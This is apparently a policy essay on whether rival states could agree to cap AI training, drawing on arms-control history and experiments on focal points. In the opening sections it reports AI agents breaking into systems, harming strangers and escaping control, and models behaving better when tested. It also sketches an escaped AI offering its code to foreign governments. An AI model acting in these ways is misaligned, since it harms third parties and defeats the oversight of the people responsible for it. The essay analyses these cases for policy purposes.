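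METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment helps decide between these readings. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

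Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

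Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. If the reviewers are right, the good record of today's models offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not share their limited abilities. This leaves a gap in the case for safety but doesn't prove that control will fail.

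### What AI researchers estimated in 2023

Another source of evidence about the danger is a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 2,778 AI researchers. Rendall and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both rely on it, and they report four of its results.

| Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI can outperform people at all tasks? | 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance | Scher and colleagues |
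| Will power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, emerge by 2043? | 40% gave at least an even chance | Rendall and colleagues |
| When will AI be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks? | A 50% chance by 2047 | Rendall and colleagues |
| Will technology then advance more than ten times as fast within five years? | More than half gave at least an even chance | Rendall and colleagues |

The question about extremely bad outcomes does not specify a cause, so respondents may have had terrorism or war in mind as well as loss of control. The question about power-seeking covers loss of control more directly, but not whether people could stop such a system. These figures show that many researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but they do not measure the danger itself, and people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

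The survey is also three years old and predates the agents involved in the 2026 incidents. Its date of 2047 looks late, since many experts now expect AI to match people at most cognitive tasks within a decade.

Individual estimates from the same period were similar. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25%. Amodei has since sounded less alarmed. When an interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether AI could kill everyone, he replied that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high", according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

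In the game models, a 10% chance of disaster removes the temptation to cheat only if a government considers the disaster at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that sees the disaster as the end of its country might well consider it that bad, but one that sees it as a very serious accident probably would not.

### Whether every state would lose

Small losses of control do not harm everyone equally. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and AISI's agents targeted strangers. An escaped American agent could likewise damage a Chinese hospital while doing little harm to its developer. As with pollution that drifts across a border, the state that is harmed has a much stronger reason to want limits than the state where the harm began. States would share the losses only if a system were powerful enough to defeat its developer as well.

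Before it reached that point, an escaped system might still need human help and could offer something in return. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose. A weak state might accept in the hope of overtaking stronger ones. That state could later lose control of the system too, but because it hoped to gain, it would be an unreliable partner in an agreement that depends on every state expecting to lose.

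The claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence gives its builder no advantage is more secure, but it does less to show that rival states share an interest in capping training than it appears to. A government must decide whether to build before it knows whether control will succeed, so building is a gamble that could end in either dominance or disaster. Unless the government is sure that control will fail, it still has a possible gain from building.

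### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even for a country that hopes to win, for three reasons.

Most obviously, the United States might lose the race, since at most one country can come first.

A race could also start a war. It would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but a weaker state falling behind might be tempted to automate them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would add to the tension between Washington and Beijing over the island.

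The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether, and Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely. Developers would have less time and money for safety research, and programmers might loosen restraints to save time. Secrecy would limit public debate and make it harder for the rivals to cooperate on safety. The danger would also come from developers other than the two leaders. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level AI, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

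If they are right, a government that could control a carefully built superintelligence might fail to control one built in a hurry. Suppose the probability of disaster from a controllable superintelligence is 10% when one state builds it alone but 40% when both race. In the two-state illustration, the payoff from a mutual race then falls from −5 to −35, so both states have more to gain from an agreement to cap training. But cheating is no less attractive, because a state that secretly builds alone has no competitor, can take its time, and still expects a payoff of 75.

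### Governments that expect to keep control

A government that expects to control superintelligence has the strongest reason to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the country could give up part of its lead to slow down when the most dangerous systems were close, finish alignment work and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

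This plan is attractive because it doesn't require the United States to trust China, and it delays the sacrifices of a pause until researchers can study the most relevant systems. But the United States would have to build a large enough lead, be willing to slow down, and solve alignment before China caught up. Its current lead is six to nine months, so even giving up all of it would not leave much time.

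Rendall and colleagues point out the risks of a Chinese attack and a dictator at home, and add that the Trump administration has said it seeks global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment.

People who fear losing control of AI do not necessarily stop building it. So8res describes company leaders who acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity but keep building it because, they say, they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has given a similar reason for taking part. One would expect this behavior in an assurance game without trust, since each participant assumes the others will race.

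Some sceptics doubt both the danger of superintelligence and the advantage it would give a state. Fearon doubts that it could disarm a nuclear power, and he asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their reply shows that Fearon's objection doesn't make superintelligence improbable, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence.

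Fearon's objection also weakens the case for racing, because a government that can't say what superintelligence is can't count on winning with it. Some sceptics think that even brilliant ideas take years to pass through procurement and production. Such delays would slow a state's rise to dominance, and they might give people time to stop an AI that had escaped control.

Whether a government wants a cap to prevent loss of control therefore depends on two beliefs.

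| Belief about control | If a controlled superintelligence would bring dominance | If it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Control will probably fail | Favours a cap but fears a more confident rival | Favours a cap and has little reason to cheat |
| Control will probably succeed | Has the strongest reason to race | Sees ordinary economic competition and little need for a cap |

Rival governments' shared interest in capping AI training is most secure when both expect control of advanced AI to fail. If they disagree, the more confident one may race and lead the other to race too, as happens in the game models. The shared-loss argument therefore holds for governments that accept its account of the danger, but the technology does not guarantee that they will accept it.

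### What could bring beliefs closer together

A simple calculation shows how much incidents can change a government's view. Suppose one official thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Both assume that incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if superintelligence is uncontrollable and a 60% chance if it isn't, since immature technology often misbehaves anyway.

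After the incidents, the first official's estimate should rise to about 14% and the second's to 1.5%. In one version of the illustration, the temptation to cheat disappeared at 47%. To reach that level, the first official would need evidence that is eight times as likely if superintelligence is uncontrollable as if it is controllable, and the second would need evidence that is about 89 times as likely. Two people can therefore interpret the same incident the same way and still disagree about what to do.

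AI incidents get lawmakers' attention. On 30 September, less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Chris Painter told the senators that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

But the people who explain an incident often have a stake in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then retreated from that claim. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to both poor security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit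 of a narrow task".

A foreign government can doubt this evidence even more easily. The July incidents all involved American models, so officials in Beijing could blame American carelessness rather than a problem their own laboratories share. If a Chinese laboratory had an incident and kept it secret, it would not persuade officials in Washington.

Shared tests could be more persuasive, especially if both governments agreed beforehand which results would count as alarming. Four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already accepted a common outside assessment by taking part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside their own organisations. No Chinese company took part, and including one would require each government to let a trusted evaluator study models that the public never sees. Testers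 would also need to allow for models that recognise a test and behave better during it.

Rendall and colleagues expect joint safety research to be possible even if broader agreements fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step. They cite a precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods of controlling AI would likewise protect both countries and could signal that neither wanted a race.

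Better methods of control would weaken the shared interest in a cap. If they cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 10%, a state would have far more reason to build superintelligence first. That would be reasonable if the methods worked, but confidence could grow faster than safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done. Permissive action links are also a warning, because they made nuclear arsenals safer without requiring either side to give up any weapons.

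## Which dangerous technologies rivals have agreed to limit

Unlike permissive action links, a training cap would require both sides to give something up, and rivals have seldom accepted such limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Two rivals who cut their forces equally would be as safe as before and richer, yet states usually arm without any agreed limit.

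### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state can prove that it is complying with a limit by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think it helps explain why rivals fail to agree on limits, which is usually attributed to fear of cheating alone.

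In one model of arms control, a state might arm in secret while another watches it. For an agreement to work, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, but monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

The first requirement depends on five quantities. A secret effort succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and the other side detects an attempt with probability τ. The effort costs k. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most they can use to reward compliance. Leaving out the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if

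[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. If, hypothetically, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the other side must detect at least 44% of attempts when a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, and at least 76% when it has a 15% chance. If any inspection that detects more than 60% of attempts would also expose the inspected state to attack, a deal is possible when the chance of success is 10% but not when it is 15%.

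Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of rivalry. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships in the Washington and London treaties without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The same governments failed to limit air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain did not want anyone to see how depleted its stocks of war material were.

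Iraq faced a harsher version of the problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. But the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

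The Cold War provides the most hopeful case. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted missiles made there. Careful engineering can therefore ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, which is encouraging for designing data-centre inspections.

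These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman therefore chose important cases, but the trade-off may not have caused that much spending.

### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain which technologies make the trade-off worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, based on its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely, and if integration is also high, they will learn more secrets by doing so.

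Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 episodes): long-range missiles after 1970, early space technology | Limits possible if inspections are restricted (16): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible with intrusive inspections (6): nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" (5): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 |

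A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need close access. They learn little else there, because nuclear plants are not integrated with the rest of a country's forces and industry. West Germany worried about industrial espionage in the 1960s, but it saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that it was not building a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States refused. By the late 1970s, satellites were also closely tied to other military and commercial space systems, and the United States would not accept inspections that might expose those systems.

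The two studies disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armies had moved them into hardened silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. Both changes probably helped, and both meant that neither side had to admit inspectors.

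Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that each examination could expose others. This argument is strong against a treaty that bans only military AI but weaker against a training cap, which would apply to every large training run, so inspectors would not need to know a run's purpose.

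Coe and Vaynman consider a similar shortcut for the 1920s. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, spies could have verified the ban, but every country would have had to do without cars and lorries. A training cap also gives up civilian benefits to make verification easier, but it is less drastic because smaller models would remain legal. Inspectors would still see inside data centres that serve banks, laboratories and perhaps armed forces, and an exemption for military training would bring back the problem of telling military and civilian training apart.

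### Five attempts at restraint

Verification can make a deal possible, but rivals must first want one. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude from a long list of historical cases that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states limit it. States weigh that value against how horrible or destabilising they find the weapon. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas but far more useful, so states have largely stopped using gas and kept their nuclear weapons.

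Five episodes cover most of the possible combinations.

| Episode | Military value forgone | Ability to verify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Poor without inspectors in the Soviet Union | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Low, since underground tests stayed legal | Good from outside | Lasting, but testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low in American eyes | Very poor | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
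| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | High in principle, but rivals could overwhelm defences | Good from satellites | Lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Almost none | States report on their own laws | Binding on every UN member, unevenly applied |

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was the most demanding proposal. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. The United States could therefore have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the agreement. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months, and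 having each country punish its own violators.

The Baruch Plan won ten votes in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Many American officials believed that their monopoly would last many years and give them influence. Stalin had already committed to building a Soviet bomb, which his scientists tested in August 1949. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity in nuclear and conventional forces might have helped, because equal rivals can more easily find a symmetrical bargain.

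The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, after they had reached rough parity and each had enough missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. If one side built missile defenses, the other could add enough missiles to overwhelm them, and both would have spent heavily but remained as vulnerable as before. Partial defenses might also have tempted a country to strike first and rely on them to stop the few missiles that survived. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two defensive sites, later reduced to one, and each side could use satellites to check for others.

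Mutual vulnerability was one of several motives for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage in the same negotiation. Governments can thus sign one limit for several reasons, as advocates of a training cap hope. The treaty lasted while both sides thought a race in missile defences was pointless. The United States, by then the stronger side, withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union was gone and Washington wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The treaty allowed a party to leave if it disclosed the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, a clause that Finke also finds in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

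Under the test ban treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where instruments abroad could detect them. Underground tests were harder to verify because small ones can resemble earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. The two superpowers went on to conduct hundreds of them. The treaty spared their citizens radioactive fallout and made it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons, while allowing their own programmes to continue. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons, refused to sign.

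Biological weapons seemed much easier to give up. In 1969 a six-month American government review concluded that they offered no compelling military advantage, and President Nixon renounced them before any treaty existed. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The United States may also have renounced germ weapons to keep other countries from acquiring them. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a large scale. The review considers it plausible that Washington feared poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb" and renounced germ weapons partly to persuade those countries that the weapons were useless.

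The Soviet Union did not share the American judgment. It signed the 1972 convention, which provides for no inspections, and then expanded a secret weapons programme disguised as civilian biotechnology. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the only agreement in their dead zone and regard it as badly flawed. The cheating did less harm to the United States than it might have, because the country had never relied on germ weapons for its defence. A state that kept to a training cap while its rival secretly built superintelligence would have no other defence to fall back on.

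The UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 in 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every UN member to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to guard the materials for making them. It adds no limits on states' own programmes beyond the treaties they have already joined, so all five permanent members could vote for it and keep their nuclear weapons.

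### Restraining others and restraining oneself

Governments readily agree to limit technologies they value little and technologies that others might acquire. They usually limit weapons they value only when parity or mutual vulnerability makes a race pointless. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was mostly an effort to restrain others. Its five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith but kept their weapons, while the other members promised not to build any. Vaynman and Volpe report that some scholars see the treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals in most things, but neither wanted more nuclear powers.

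A training cap would stop the United States and China from racing each other and, if other states joined, would stop those states from catching up through larger training runs. Washington and Beijing may find limits on other states easier to accept than limits on themselves. Their support for rules against the spread of AI is therefore poor evidence that either would accept a cap on its own training.

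Scharre and Lamberth note that states have mostly refrained from using gas against enemies who could retaliate with it, even though gas is useful in battle. It forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and makes them shoot less accurately. Fear of reprisal restrained states more than the law did. A training cap could rely on the same fear if each side knew that cheating would lead its rival to resume training at once. But a gas attack is obvious within minutes, whereas a secret training run could give the cheating side a lead before anyone noticed.

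### Where each AI danger fits

The risk that AI will help terrorists build weapons closely matches the one Resolution 1540 addresses, so the resolution is a precedent for rules on access and release, but not for a limit on what states themselves may train.

Offensive cyber capability has the worst precedents, because it is in the dead zone and no treaty limits the possession of cyber weapons. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, even though states can then respond only after the damage is done. Rules against attacking hospitals would follow that advice, but a training cap would not, because it would limit a capability.

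Automated AI research looks most like the atomic bomb in 1946. One side is ahead, the prize may be enormous, and any order of concessions would favour somebody. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that AI is harder to limit because its strategic value has no obvious plateau, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. The logic of the ABM Treaty depends on such a plateau. Automated research could also make a secret effort more likely to succeed, and in Coe and Vaynman's model inspectors would then have to catch more attempts.

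The United States leads in AI by only months, whereas its atomic monopoly lasted four years, so in this respect the prospects for an agreement are better than in 1946. Two rival governments that each doubted they would win the race could still agree to limits that bind both equally, which the Baruch Plan of 1946 did not offer. If one of them pulled far ahead, talks would be more likely to fail, as that plan did.

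Loss of control that causes limited damage resembles fallout from nuclear tests, which also exposed people in the countries doing the testing. The test ban reduced the harm but left the weapons programmes in place. Governments might similarly agree to isolate AI systems during testing and report escapes while continuing to train larger models. Those rules would be useful, but they would not cap training.

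Superintelligence has no single precedent. If both governments thought nobody could control it, it would resemble a germ weapon certain to infect its user. If they thought control was likely, the closest parallel would be the Baruch Plan. There is also the risk, seen in the Soviet germ programme, that one government gives up a weapon as useless while its rival signs the same treaty and secretly tries to make the weapon work.

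A cap would also set a limit before the dangerous system existed. Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans work better when they describe what a weapon is meant to do than when they rely on technical details. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. A limit in FLOP is also a technical detail, and better training methods could let developers build the dangerous system without exceeding it. A ban on "building superintelligence" would still apply as methods improved, but it would be harder to verify because inspectors cannot measure what a developer intends.

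### How much the past can tell

There are few cases, and they are not independent, since the same two superpowers negotiated most of the nuclear agreements and one treaty often prepared the way for the next. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. The plan's history can therefore show how negotiators get into difficulty, but not how often such plans fail.

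Other explanations fit some of the evidence. An analysis in War on the Rocks looks beyond the American-Russian cases and finds that states have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's own 2026 book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement between adversaries possible. A political upheaval might therefore improve the prospects for limiting a technology now in the dead zone, though it would not make the technology easier to inspect.

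Existing treaties are also a biased sample. States sign agreements whose limits they expect to tolerate, so good compliance may show only that they gave up little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The Soviet germ programme supports the institute's doubt about hostile governments, but the limits on missiles and missile defences show that governments sometimes restrict weapons they consider very important.

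Vaynman and Volpe reduce the bias by including failed negotiations and technologies that no treaty covers. But they leave out technologies that merely support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI has much in common with these. No international agreement limits these supporting technologies, partly because, according to Vaynman and Volpe, states would have gained little from mutual restraint. Advanced AI may be the first technology of this type that is dangerous enough for rivals to want a limit. If so, there is no close precedent for either success or failure in limiting it.

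AI's usefulness to civilians is the most serious difference. In the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy would be worth, and governments owned nearly all of it. Private companies develop AI, and millions of businesses already use it. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, while one AI model can both advance science and help kill people.

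In the two-state illustration, a state gave up an ordinary benefit of 5 by accepting a cap. If the benefit were 15, both sides would still prefer a cap on automated research to a race, because the remaining danger is 30. They would no longer prefer a cap on superintelligence that both believed controllable, because the remaining danger is only 10. High civilian value therefore does not rule out a cap, but governments must believe the danger is greater before they accept one.

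States have occasionally limited a useful civilian product. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the agreements in Finke's survey, led states to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and measurements convinced governments that the damage was real. Smaller AI models could partly substitute for larger ones, but a cap would offer less protection as the smaller models came closer to matching the larger ones.

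## Experiments on focal points and the search for a bright line

Fear of reprisal helps explain why Germany, Britain and the United States did not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War, but not why they settled on using none at all. They could have allowed it for defenders only, or against soldiers but not towns. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argues that "no gas" was almost the only rule that each side could expect the other to think of (Schelling, 1980). His argument bears on any limit between rivals who distrust each other, including a cap on AI training.

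### Why "no gas" is easier to settle on than "some gas"

A husband and wife who lose each other in a department store each try to think of a place where the other would expect to meet. Schelling calls such a place a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because it stands out to all of them. It should be unique, so the lost-and-found desk is no use if the store has several, but it need not be fair or convenient.

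Schelling tried problems like this on small groups. He asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, with both players in a pair getting nothing if their claims totaled more than $100, and 36 claimed $50. In another problem, two commanders each had to draw the line where their troops would stop, and only matching lines would avoid a battle. About six in ten people drew the line along the map's only river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

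A rule that allows "some gas" has the same defect as those 14 lines. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances, and they will guess differently, whereas a rule of "no gas" has only one version.

A simple limit is also easier to maintain once it is in place. Schelling imagines a negotiator who has demanded 60% and retreats to 50%. The negotiator can stop there, but at 49% the other side will expect the retreat to continue. Similarly, a small breach of a vague limit could be a mistake, a test or the start of something larger, and a distrustful rival will assume the worst. Under a ban on gas, any use is an obvious breach, so neither side has to interpret it. Schelling concludes that such limits must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous".

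Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. A small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than heavy artillery, but no particular size of weapon or type of target stands out as a place to stop, so the only stable limit is not to use nuclear weapons at all. That limit rests on a shared expectation, which he thought might not survive the first use. Governments can also strengthen or weaken the limit in peacetime. Even talking about a test ban reinforces the idea that nuclear weapons are different, while using nuclear explosives for digging would erode it.

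Schelling's case against quantities is strongest for tacit agreements, which rivals reach without negotiating. Rivals who can talk often settle on numbers, though usually very simple ones. Governments deciding how to fund the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration in the 1940s considered many formulas and chose a flat 1% of national output, which the United States also happened to prefer. A limit in FLOP is therefore possible in a negotiated treaty, but negotiators still need an answer to "If not here, where?", which Schelling sees as the decisive question.

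### What laboratory experiments found

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people think about each other in this way. They let some participants answer questions such as "Write down any year" however they liked. They paired others with an unknown person in the room and told them to try to give the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces some of the results.

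| Question | Answer | Chosen when answering freely | Chosen when trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Any colour | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% |
| Any positive number | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% |

When asked to name a year, many people who answered freely gave the year of their own birth, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). Those trying to match another participant mostly wrote 1990, the current year. The chance that two random participants would both write 1990 was under 1% among people answering freely and 37% among those trying to match. Blue was the most popular colour among free choosers, but those trying to match preferred red. People trying to match were evidently considering what a stranger would expect them to choose.

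*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) studied what happens when people, unlike those in that experiment, care which answer wins. The *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* gives the study's instructions. Students in a class each chose X or Y and won money only if an anonymous classmate chose the same letter. In the equal version, a match paid each player $5. In the unequal version, a match on X paid one player $5 and the other $6, and a match on Y reversed the amounts.

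When the prizes were equal, 76% of players chose X, so two players paired at random would match 64% of the time. When the prizes were unequal, only 33% of the players who would get less from X chose it, compared with 61% of those who would get more. The matching rate fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing coins. A one-dollar difference was enough to stop the obvious answer from helping players match, although both would have been better off with either match than with none.

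Larger sums did not help players coordinate when their payoffs were unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 students choose once between A and B. When both players stood to win the same amount, they matched about 75% of the time for 50 pence, 72% for £5 and 96% for £15. When one player stood to win 20% more than the other, they matched about 50% of the time at every level. In the largest unequal game, the less favoured player would have received £15 if both had chosen A, but players could expect only about £8 on average.

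Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal prizes make people think about their own interests instead of looking for a rule that works for both. They could not tell whether players overlooked the obvious label or doubted that their partners would follow it.

Schelling's own results were more encouraging. In one of his games, a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails reversed the prizes. About 70% of each group chose heads, so randomly paired players would match about 58% of the time. But the later experiments are better evidence, because they paid real money and his sample was small and informal.

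People can also fail to coordinate when there are too many obvious answers. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. When the cards named two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22% did, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two presidents. Yet 80% of a separate group identified Tianjin when asked which card was different. People could spot the odd card, but the famous names distracted them from choosing it. The dangers of AI present a similar problem, since terrorism, cyberattack and superintelligence all attract attention.

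### From students to states

A student who fails to match gets nothing, whereas a state that fails to agree on a cap can still race and may hope to win. Students also don't have to worry about cheating, because their choices are final. The games therefore resemble a negotiation between two governments that already prefer any of several caps to a race and trust each other to comply. A focal point can help such governments choose one of the caps, but it cannot give a government a reason to want a cap or remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

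Unlike most of these students, governments can also talk to each other. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 experiment by Andrea Isoni and colleagues in which pairs had 90 seconds to divide discs worth money on a screen. If both players still claimed the same disc when time ran out, neither got anything. The discs' positions did not matter under the rules, but in one game the player with the more valuable discs nearby earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. In many other matches, both players held out until one gave way just before the deadline. Focal points still had some influence when people could negotiate, but communication did not prevent brinkmanship.

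Robert Sugden, who worked on both that experiment and the 1994 one, sees a possible parallel in the Cold War. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. Sugden told the American Economic Association that both decisions may have reflected a tacit agreement to concede in each other's spheres of influence. This is plausible, but fear of nuclear war would explain both decisions equally well.

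Different options may also stand out in different countries. Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss an earlier study in which Dutch participants tended to match by choosing the odd one out, the little-known German town of Mannheim, while English participants tended to choose the most famous city, Paris. The two groups saw different lists, so the contrast may not be cultural. Still, American and Chinese officials should not assume that a line that seems obvious to one side is obvious to the other.

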